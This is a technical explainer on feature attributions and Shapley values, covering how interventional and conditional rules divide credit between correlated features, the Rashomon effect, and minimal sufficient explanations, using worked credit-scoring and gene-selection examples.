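# Correlated features, the Rashomon effect and underspecified explanations of a prediction

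## Attributions, redundant features and equally accurate models

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to a particular output. People usually take the input with the highest score as the reason for the output, but this can be wrong even when the software works as designed. Two inputs may carry the same information, in which case the credit can go to either or both. An output may also have several reasons, each sufficient alone. And very different models may fit the same data equally well, so an input that one model depends on heavily may play no part in another. The problem now extends to language models because some researchers train them to explain their own answers, using attributions as the correct explanations.

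### Scoring the inputs of a model

A feature is one input to a model, such as a column of patients' ages in a table, a word in a sentence, or a piece of information supplied with a question. A prediction is the output the model computes from the features, such as the probability that a borrower will default. If f is the model and x = (x1, …, xd) are the features of one case, the prediction is f(x). An attribution is a set of d numbers, one for each feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a way of distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features.

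Many methods compute the scores by removing a feature and observing how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published methods of this kind. They liken the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that differ in only one respect. A model built for twenty features will rarely run on nineteen, so each method needs a way to handle the missing one. Some substitute zero or another neutral value, some draw values from other rows of the data, and a few train a separate model for every subset of the features.

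The simplest score is the removal effect: the change in the output when one deletes or replaces a single feature and keeps the rest. The other basic score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. They arrive one at a time, each receives credit for the change in the output on its arrival, and the Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders of arrival. As Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) write it in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, with only the letters changed:

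$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\right]$$

R runs over the d! orders of the features, S_R is the set of features that come before feature i in R, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known.

The two scores differ for a hypothetical loan applicant whose predicted risk of default is 10% when the model has no information about her, 14% with only her income, 16% with only her debts, and 26% with both. Removing her income from the full record lowers the prediction from 26% to 16%, a removal effect of 10 points, and removing her debts lowers it by 12 points. The Shapley values average over both orders in which the features can be added. Income adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, for an average of 7, while debts add 6 or 12, for an average of 9. The Shapley values sum to 16 points, the difference between 10% and 26%.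 The removal effects sum to 22 because each counts only the case in which the feature is added last.

The function v depends on how the unknown features are filled in. An interventional value function fills them in independently of the known ones, so it may combine this applicant's income with a random person's debts. A conditional value function uses values that are likely given the known features, such as the debts typical of people on her income. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two rules agree only when the features are independent of one another. Most real tables contain dependent features.

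### Correlation and redundancy

Two features are correlated when they tend to vary together. The usual correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relation follows a straight line, though writers on attribution often use "correlation" for any statistical dependence. Redundancy is a stronger condition, in which features carry the same information about the outcome, so one can replace another. Height and weight are correlated but not redundant for most medical purposes, since a doctor who knows a patient's height still learns something from their weight. The same temperature recorded in Celsius and Fahrenheit gives two redundant features.

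Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, state one relevant test exactly. A feature is conditionally irrelevant when, given all the other features, it is independent of the outcome:

$$I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and X_{-j} is every feature except the j-th. By this test, the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns are each irrelevant, because each can be calculated from the other. But removing both would remove the temperature from the data.

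The test also differs from checking whether a formula uses the feature. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the two tests identify the same irrelevant features in one idealised setting, where the outcome is an exact and sufficiently regular function of the features and the feature being tested is non-redundant, meaning that the other features do not already determine its value. A function can depend on a redundant feature even though that feature adds no information.

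### The Rashomon effect

When features are redundant, two models can use different ones and be equally accurate. This is an instance of what Leo Breiman (2001) called the Rashomon effect, in which there are often many different equations within one class of functions that reach about the same minimum error. He took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different testimony about the same violent incident.

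Breiman's original example was linear regression, where an analyst wants the best equation that uses only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 five-variable subsets. The analyst normally keeps the one with the lowest error, but many others generally have errors within 1% of it. Breiman printed three equations to show what such near-ties might look like. One uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. Each equation would give a client a different view of which variables matter.

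These equations illustrate the effect but don't demonstrate it, because he attached no dataset to them. In his own experiments, he could remove a random 2–3% of the training data and get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from new random weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. He did not present the idea as wholly his own, and quoted a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder warned that data will often point almost equally to several models.

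Rudin, Zhong and colleagues provided better documented evidence in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). They trained seven kinds of model on a 23-feature loan dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, and all had accuracies between about 70% and 74%. For four of the models, they scrambled one variable at a time and measured the increase in loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions. Scrambling the external risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) by 18% and that of logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling the borrower's revolving-credit burden raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not change that of a two-layer additive model. The standard errors were two percentage points or less, so chance differences between training samples do not explain gaps this large.

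To reason about "all the good models" one has to say which models count. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, do so with a class of models F, a loss L, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : \mathbb{E}[L(f,Z)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\mathrm{ref}},Z)] + \epsilon \,\}$$

where Z is a case together with its true outcome and 𝔼 is the average over the population. In words, the set holds every model in F whose expected loss exceeds that of the reference model by no more than ε. The reference can be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging the severity of injuries. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, use the best model in the class instead.

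The formula includes only loss, so it doesn't specify how the models in the set differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of near-optimal models from two ways in which they may differ. They may give different predictions for the same case, or the same prediction based on different features. The second, which the paper calls decision-basis multiplicity, bears most directly on explanations.

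### Four models that agree on all the data

The FICO models differ in several ways at once, including in some of their predictions. A much smaller example isolates how a model uses its features. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider two binary features, x1 and x2, that are both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half. Their model outputs x1. One can imagine x1 and x2 as missed-payment flags that two credit bureaus copy from the same lender's file, with an output of 1 meaning "will default".

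Three other models also fit the data. The first outputs x2, the second outputs 1 if at least one flag is 1 (x1 OR x2), and the third outputs 1 only if both are (x1 AND x2).

| x1 | x2 | Share of the data | Model "x1" | Model "x2" | Model "x1 OR x2" | Model "x1 AND x2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | half | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
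| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four models give identical outputs on every row that occurs, so they have exactly the same loss whatever the true outcomes are. If F contains all four, a Rashomon set that includes one of them includes the others, even at a tolerance of zero. The list is also complete, because the data fix the output on the top two rows and leave a free yes-or-no choice on each of the bottom two, which gives four possible functions.

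The models differ only on rows that nobody has observed. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) makes the general point that two models that reach their decisions by different processes must differ on some possible input, but comparing their predictions on a dataset won't reveal this if the dataset contains no such input. It cites two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction on every point, although the explanation for one rested on gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments. The four-model example is stricter in this respect than the better-known "Rashomon quartet" of *Performance is not enough* (2023), whose four models, built on one synthetic dataset, match only in overall performance.

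The unobserved rows matter once something breaks the link between the features. If one bureau corrects a mistaken flag and the other does not, the borrower's decision depends on which of the four models the bank installed. On the observed data, some attribution methods give different scores for the four models, while others give the same scores for all four.

### What "the reason" can mean

Someone who asks why a model made a prediction may want to know what that model relied on, what any good model must rely on, or what produces the outcome in the world. An attribution can be correct for one of these questions and wrong for the others.

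Suppose a bank uses the model "x1" and turns down an applicant with both flags set. The model relied only on the first bureau's flag, since no change to x2 would alter the output. Chen and colleagues use a rejected loan applicant as their standard example of someone who needs an explanation of one particular model, because she wants to know what to change. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this kind of inquiry a model audit. An auditor may reasonably care about the unobserved rows of the table, because they show how the model would behave if the flags disagreed.

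Suppose instead that the bank wants to know which data it must keep buying. It then needs to know what any good model must rely on. A good model doesn't have to rely on the first bureau's flag, because the model "x2" does equally well without it. The bank can do without either flag, but if the flags are informative about default, it needs at least one of them. No attribution for the model "x1" could show this, since it is computed from that model alone. Fisher and colleagues address the question by looking for the lowest and highest degree to which any model in the Rashomon set relies on a feature. For x1 in the example, the lowest is zero.

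The causes of a model's output can differ from the causes of the outcome it predicts. Borrowers default because they lose a job or fall ill, and both flags may only be effects of those events. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of cause, noting that the inputs cause the output inside the computer even if the thing predicted causes the features in the world, as a disease causes the symptoms used to predict it. Chen and colleagues use cancer biology as an example of a question about the world. Researchers there look for the genes that determine a patient's response to a drug and care little about any single fitted model, since many models may represent the process equally well. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even careful analysis of a predictive model yields only associations, and that a causal conclusion needs further assumptions. Random assignment of the feature is the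 clearest way to satisfy those assumptions.

Researchers often draw conclusions about the world from a model without those assumptions. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. SHAP is a popular method based on Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs around one case. About 42.5% of the studies treated the resulting scores as evidence about relationships in the data. One, for example, interpreted them as showing what drives hotel guests' satisfaction.

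People read causes into predictive models before these methods existed. In the late 1970s Breiman built a decision tree to analyse delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the state's judges. One branch split off District N, where cases took longer. On his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The split showed that the district helped to predict delay, which is equally compatible with slow judges, harder cases or too few courtrooms.

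## How attribution methods divide credit between correlated features

Correlated features make attributions ambiguous even when there is only one model to explain. Shapley values depend both on the model and on how one fills in the features treated as missing. When features are correlated, the two standard ways of filling them in give different scores, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which to use.

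### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders of arrival. In many of those orders the same set of features comes before feature i, so most papers group them and sum over sets instead:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

D is the set of all d features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before feature i. With only two features, the score of the first is

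$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\right]$$

The interventional and conditional value functions are

$$v_{\mathrm{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] \qquad v_{\mathrm{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here x_S holds the known values of the case being explained, X is a random case from the population, and X_S̄ is the part of X that fills in the missing features. If we know only that an applicant earns $40,000, the interventional rule gives everyone in the data that income and averages the model's outputs, while the conditional rule averages the outputs only for people who earn that amount. Many papers call the interventional rule "marginal" and the conditional rule "observational".

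A very simple model shows the difference. Let f = x1, and let x1 and x2 follow a joint Gaussian distribution in which each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and their correlation is r. Under both rules v(∅) is 0, the average output, and v({1}) and v({1,2}) are both x1. The rules differ only on v({2}), the output when x2 alone is known. The interventional rule ignores the link between the features, so v({2}) stays at the average, 0. The conditional rule uses the link, and the expected value of x1 given x2 is r·x2. Putting these into the two-feature formula gives

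$$\text{interventional: } (\phi_1, \phi_2) = (x_1,\; 0) \qquad \text{conditional: } (\phi_1, \phi_2) = \left(x_1 - \tfrac{r x_2}{2},\; \tfrac{r x_2}{2}\right)$$

If r is 0.9 and both features equal 1, the conditional scores are 0.55 for x1 and 0.45 for x2, so x2 gets 45% of the credit even though the model never uses it. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.8, an ordinary pair of values at this correlation, x2 scores higher than x1 (0.36 compared with 0.14). Someone who took the top score as the reason for the prediction would then name a feature that has no effect on the output.

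The conditional rule also evens out the scores of features that the model does use. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for any linear model of two correlated features. If the model is 2·x1 + 3·x2, both features equal 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the interventional scores are 2 and 3, while the conditional scores are 2.45 and 2.55.

The conditional rule can credit a feature the model doesn't use without breaking the Shapley axiom that a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the value function v, not to the model f. Under the conditional rule, x2 adds something to v because learning x2 alone moves the expected output from 0 to r·x2. People usually want a guarantee that a feature the model ignores will score zero, which the interventional rule provides and the conditional rule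 does not.

### Scores for the four credit models

The same calculation works for the four credit models "x1", "x2", "x1 OR x2" and "x1 AND x2", which agree on every row of the data because the two flags are always equal. The table gives each flag's score for a borrower with both set. The simplest way to fill in a missing flag is with a fixed baseline, here (0, 0), which compares the borrower with someone with a clean record.

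| Model | Baseline (0, 0) | Interventional, averaged over the data | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x1 OR x2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| x1 AND x2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The scores in the last two columns are smaller because half the population has both flags set, so the average output is 1/2 and only 1/2 is left to divide. Apart from scale, the baseline and interventional columns match. Both give different scores to the models "x1" and "x2", and both give the same scores to OR and AND, because averaging over orders removes the distinction between a change at the first flag in the order and a change at the second.

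The conditional column is the same for all four models. Anyone who knows that one flag is 1 knows that the other is too, so v rises from 1/2 to 1 once either flag is known, whatever the model does with it. Janzing and colleagues published this calculation for the model "x1", where the unused flag scores 1/4. Any two models that agree on every case that occurs in the population get the same conditional scores, because the conditional rule averages a model's outputs only over those cases. An auditor who has only the conditional scores can't tell which bureau's file the bank uses.

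Using a fixed baseline also involves an arbitrary choice. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) show this in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* with a linear model that includes gender. If the data code men as 0, an all-zeros baseline gives gender a score of 0 for a man. If the data code men as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, the same man's score is −10, even though the two models make identical predictions. Averaging over the population avoids this problem, which is one reason the interventional and conditional rules are the most common.

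### What each rule costs

The interventional rule separates "x1" from "x2" by running the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. In Rozenfeld's example, a table records each person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, and the rule can create a licensed driver who is too young to have a licence. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe an analyst who adds a third feature equal to the product of the first two. When the rule replaces that feature's value with one from another row, it almost certainly no longer equals the product. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output on them is an extrapolation, but it still contributes to the explanation of a normal case.

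This makes the scores open to manipulation. Suppose x1 is a protected characteristic and x2 is a perfect proxy for it. If a lender replaces the model "x1" with the model "x2", no decision about any real applicant changes, but the interventional score of the protected characteristic falls to zero. Kumar and colleagues cite a more elaborate attack by Slack and others, who made discriminatory models look fair by building them to discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial cases that the explanation software generates.

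The conditional rule avoids impossible inputs but also needs a model of how the features depend on each other. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation for d features requires 2^d distributions, one for every set of known features. For 20 features that is about a million. Chen, Covert and colleagues illustrate the shortage of data with a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Few people in any dataset are exactly that height, so the average may be based on that person alone. Including people of similar height helps, but it requires a definition of "similar", and matching data become scarce again when many features are known at once.

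In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) developed four ways to estimate the missing distributions. The first assumes all features are jointly Gaussian. The second keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes a Gaussian form only for the dependence between them. The third weights the training rows by their similarity to the known values. The fourth uses those weights when few features are known and a Gaussian method when many are. Any of these can be wrong, and Chen, Covert and colleagues note that one can't measure the error outside simple synthetic cases, because the true conditional averages are unknown.

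Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets the known features as the interventional rule does, but uses a classifier to discard combinations too far from the real data. This protects the explanation against changes to the model's behaviour where no data exist, and Taufiq and colleagues find it less sensitive to correlation than the conditional rule. But it can't help with exact copies. For the two flags, it would discard (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all four models would again score 1/4 and 1/4. Any method that evaluates these models only on rows that occur has the same limitation.

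### Adding a copy of a feature

Kumar and colleagues identify another problem with the conditional rule. Its scores depend on how many copies of a feature someone lists. Their argument is algebraic, but we can illustrate it with the loan applicant from the introduction. Her predicted risk was 10% with nothing known, 14% with her income, 16% with her debts and 26% with both, which gave income 7 points and debts 9. Suppose that these figures come from the conditional rule, and that the bank adds a duplicate of the debts column to its table.

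The copy adds no information, so no prediction changes, but the three columns can now arrive in six orders. Income comes first in a third of them and adds 4 points. In the other two thirds, it follows at least one debt column and adds 10, so its score is 4/3 + 20/3 = 8. Each debt column gets credit only when it arrives before the other. It comes first in a third of the orders, adding 6 points, and second, after income, in a sixth of them, adding 12, so its score is 2 + 2 = 4.

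| | Income | Debts | Copy of debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 7 | 9 | – |
| With the copy | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Income has now replaced debts as the main reason for the prediction. Adding the two debt scores together doesn't fully fix this, because they sum to 8, while the single column scored 9. The interventional rule avoids this problem if the model ignores the new column, because that column scores zero and the other interventional scores stay the same. If the bank retrains the model and the new version uses both columns, the interventional scores may change too, but then the model has also changed.

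Exact copies are rare, but someone always has to decide which columns count as separate features. Kumar and colleagues describe two fairness audits of effectively the same model. One lists only a sensitive feature, and the other also lists a harmless-looking feature perfectly correlated with it. The audits would report different numbers. The list of features can even include some that the model doesn't take as inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed conditional scores for those four features and for body mass index, which the model doesn't use. Body mass index received credit because it is correlated with the features in the model, and the scores of the others fell.

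Aas and colleagues suggest adding up the scores within clusters of correlated features and reporting the totals. This helps when several related columns each score too low for a top-ten list but their combined score would be high enough. The totals still depend on the list of columns, as the debts example shows, and the analyst has to choose a measure of correlation and the number of clusters.

### The dispute over which rule is right

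The disagreement comes partly from how SHAP was introduced. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with the conditional rule but computed them with the interventional one, assuming for simplicity that the features are independent. Aas and colleagues took the definition as correct and the computation as a rough approximation to improve. They want v(S) to be the best guess of the model's output given only the features in S, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

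Janzing and colleagues replied later in 2019 that the approximation had been right all along and the definition wrong. A program's inputs cause its output, they argue, so an attribution should measure what happens when one sets an input to a value. Observing that x1 has a certain value also tells one something about x2, and the conditional average mixes the two effects. Setting x1 inside the computer leaves x2 as it was. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone sets and does not merely observe,

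$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. This requires no theory of how income and debts affect each other in the world.

Each group found in experiments that its own rule did better, but the two groups measured error against different answers. Aas and colleagues simulated data with known dependence and counted the exact conditional score as the truth. In a test with ten skewed features, the standard software had an average error of 1.18 and their best method 0.20. Janzing and colleagues used linear models on simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity. They counted a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the truth, which for a linear model is the interventional score, and found smaller errors for the interventional scores. The experiments show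 how well each method estimates its target, but not which target to prefer.

The choice of attribution method can reverse the explanation of a prediction. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, then compared their method's attributions with those of the standard software. The two largely agreed on features that were nearly independent of the others but differed widely on strongly dependent ones, such as the highest balance in the checking account. When they combined the features into twelve groups, the same group raised one customer's predicted risk the most under their method and lowered it the most under the standard software.

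Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020 that interventional and conditional scores are each right for a different task. They called interventional scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and tested each claim on a separate case.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by one of the two kinds of score, then replaced up to ten of them with their population averages, starting with the highest-ranked, as if the applicant were acting on the explanation. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The experiment still has a practical lesson, which is that a rejected applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the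 model ignores.

They used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 and some noise, so they knew the true causes. They then fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes by average score. At every position in the ranking, the genes ranked that high by conditional score included more of the 40 causal genes than those ranked that high by interventional score. If the lasso drops a causal gene but keeps one correlated with it, the causal gene's interventional score is zero, while its conditional score includes some of the other gene's credit.

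The conditional rule also shifts credit from a causal gene to a correlated gene that has no effect, so its ranking is better suited to choosing genes for further tests than to identifying causes. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features. The interventional scores then recovered more of the causal genes than they had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations behind the conditional scores took six hours.

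### Which question each rule answers

The interventional rule is suited to showing what a particular model relied on, because it gives zero credit to inputs the model ignores. Its dependence on unobserved cases matters less to a user who meets only normal cases than to an auditor. The rule doesn't show what any good model must rely on or what produces the outcome in the world.

The conditional rule measures how informative a feature's value is about the model's output in a given population, which is not quite what any of the three questions asks for. It can reveal that a model's output tracks a protected characteristic through proxies, a use that both Chen and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues mention. As evidence about the world, it yields candidates, as in the gene experiment. It fails as a test of what any good model must rely on, because it gives both credit flags a positive score even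 though a good model can do without either one.

People who use the software may not know that there is a choice of rule. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for models built from decision trees, apply the interventional rule by default. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes that rule as the most common. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and offer a ten-item checklist of what authors should report, including the value function. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The choice of rule also affects any training labels that researchers derive from the scores.

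### Using causal knowledge

Some researchers try to settle how credit is divided by using information about which features cause which. Asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example with f = x1, r = 0.9 and both features equal to 1, the conditional rule gives scores of (1, 0) if x1 causes x2, because x1 must come first. If x2 causes x1, the scores are (0.1, 0.9).

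The average of these two results is (0.55, 0.45), the ordinary conditional score. Rozenfeld shows that the conditional score is such an average for any model with two features, and concludes that the conditional rule is fundamentally flawed because it treats a correlation as if each feature caused the other. This objection is strong against anyone who reads the scores as causes, but weaker against Aas and colleagues' reading, in which v(S) is only a best guess from partial knowledge.

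A causal order can also partly deal with copies. If the second debts column always comes after the original, it scores zero. Kumar and colleagues expect the remaining scores to return to their earlier values, but in the loan example that happens only if the copy always comes after income as well. With equal weight on the three orders that put the copy after the original, income and debts get 8 points each instead of 7 and 9.

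Heskes and others' *causal Shapley values* fill in missing features using the causal links between features. Taufiq and colleagues explain that Heskes and others intervene on the real-world features, so a change in income may also change debts, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervene only on the numbers that enter the program. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies the asymmetric version to genetic data. In its small worked examples, it finds that restricting the orders makes no difference under the interventional rule, because that rule has already cut the links between features. The main obstacle to all these methods is that they need causal knowledge. Chen, Covert and colleagues observe that nobody knows the causal graph in the vast majority of applications.

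### Testing for redundancy

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, score a feature by its smallest contribution across different feature orders instead of its average contribution. They also use a different value function, in which v(S) measures how well the best possible predictor could do with the features in S. The scores therefore describe how the features relate to the outcome, not why a particular model made a particular prediction.

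Zheng and Raskutti give the example of a chain in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and x3 influences the outcome, with independent noise of variance 1 at each step. Once x3 is known, x1 and x2 add no information about the outcome. All three features still have positive Shapley values (2/6, 5/6 and 11/6), because x1 adds information when it comes first and x2 adds information whenever it comes before x3. Their smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only x3. Zheng and Raskutti prove that a minimum of zero identifies redundant features exactly, provided that a feature that adds nothing to some set of other features also adds nothing when that set is enlarged.

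Simulations with 20 features repeated the feature selection on 100 samples and measured how much the chosen sets overlapped. The average overlap was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap in four settings, and 0.67 to 0.74 for a standard method that drops one feature at a time and checks the loss in accuracy. Running the standard method on many subsamples and keeping the features it chose most often made it about as stable, but took much longer.

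MinShap comes closer than either Shapley rule to measuring what any good model must rely on, but it evaluates features one at a time. The two credit flags would both score zero, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns, so an analyst shouldn't drop all zero-scoring features at once.

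## Predictions with more than one sufficient reason

A bank may know its model completely and still be unable to single out one reason for a decision. Suppose the model is "x1 OR x2", where x1 and x2 are missed-payment flags, and a borrower has both flags set to 1. Setting either flag alone to 0 leaves the prediction at 1, so both removal effects are 0. If the model is "x1 AND x2" instead, setting either flag to 0 changes the prediction to 0, so both removal effects are 1. Taken at face value, these effects imply that neither flag matters under OR and that each flag is wholly responsible under AND.

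The Shapley values avoid both extremes, but with a clean record as the baseline they are 1/2 for each flag under both models. The borrower therefore can't tell from them how many flags she needs to get corrected to reverse the decision, which is one under AND and both under OR.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a prediction if changing it alone could change the prediction. A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define sufficiency formally. With the letters changed, a set S is sufficient for the prediction f(v) on a case v when

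$$\forall x:\; x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

A set of features S is sufficient for the output on an input v if every possible input that agrees with v on S gets the same output. The set of all features is always sufficient, so knowing that it is sufficient explains nothing. The informative sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed.

| Model | Removal effects at (1, 1) | Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | Minimal sufficient sets at (1, 1) |
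|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | {x1} |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | {x2} |
| x1 OR x2 | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | {x1} and {x2} |
| x1 AND x2 | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | {x1, x2} |

The removal effects also differ across the four models, but the zeros for OR look the same as the zero for a feature the model ignores. A feature is necessary exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. The two minimal sufficient sets for OR share no features, so no feature is necessary and each removal effect is zero.

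A prediction is overdetermined when two or more separate groups of features would each have produced it alone. The same model can make some predictions that are overdetermined and others that are not. For a borrower with a clean record, both flags are 0 and both models predict repayment. The AND model's prediction is overdetermined because either 0 would have been enough, while the OR model's is not because it requires both. If both flags were 1, both models would predict default, and only the OR model's prediction would be overdetermined.

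The phrase "whatever values the other features take" covers the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the bank's data. On the rows that do occur, {x1} and {x2} are each sufficient under all four models, so these sets, like conditional Shapley values, do not distinguish the models.

### Finding the sufficient sets

The direct way to find the minimal sets is to test every subset of features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, do this for models small enough to write out as a truth table, which lists the output for every possible input. They fix each subset's features at their values in the case being explained, look up the output for every combination of values for the remaining features, and record whether the prediction changes.

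One of their examples has three yes-or-no features, and the first determines which of the other two the model uses. A lender, for instance, might look at salary if an applicant has a job and at savings if she doesn't. An applicant with a job, a good salary and good savings gets the loan, and this decision has two minimal sufficient sets. A job and a good salary are enough whatever her savings are. A good salary and good savings are also enough, because she would get the loan with or without the job. Salary is the only necessary feature because it is the only one in both sets.

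The same tables yield the minimal sets of features whose change could reverse a decision, which Huang and Marques-Silva call contrastive explanations. Here the applicant would lose the loan if her salary became too low, or if she lost both her job and her savings. Every contrastive set shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient set, and one can calculate either collection from the other.

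With 20 binary features, there are about a million subsets to test and as many rows in the truth table, and each extra feature doubles both numbers. Finding one minimal set takes far fewer tests. One can start with all the features fixed, free them one at a time, and fix a feature again if freeing it lets the prediction change. Each test must still cover every combination of the freed features' values, which is hard when the model is large.

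The result also depends on the order in which features are freed. For the OR model, freeing x1 first leaves {x2}, and freeing x2 first leaves {x1}. Software that stops after finding one reason does not show that the other exists.

Some predictions have too many minimal sufficient sets to list. If a model outputs 1 when at least 10 of 20 binary features are 1, an input where all 20 features are 1 has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets, one for each choice of ten features. For image classifiers, *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) derives an exponential upper bound on the number of explanations and shows that it is tight.

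Practical methods relax the definition. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) counts part of a picture as sufficient if the classifier keeps at least 90% of its confidence when the rest is masked. The researchers divided each of 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sufficient parts. When two parts could share at most one patch, about 30% of the photographs had more than one sufficient part. The search followed only the most promising combinations of patches, so it may have missed some sufficient parts.

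### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. They object to Shapley values because the scores can conflict with this classification. In the lender example, the applicant's job is relevant. But if each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values are 0.375 for salary, 0.125 for savings and 0 for the job. Learning that she has a job raises the expected output by 1/4 when only her salary is known and lowers it by 1/4 when only her savings are known, and these effects cancel.

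An irrelevant feature can even get the highest score. Another of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples works like an alarm with three sensors and a switch, which sounds only if the switch is on and exactly one sensor reads 0. When the switch is on and all three sensors read 1, the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings are the only minimal sufficient set, because they keep the alarm silent whether the switch is on or off. The switch is therefore irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is about 0.17, larger in size than the −0.12 of each sensor.

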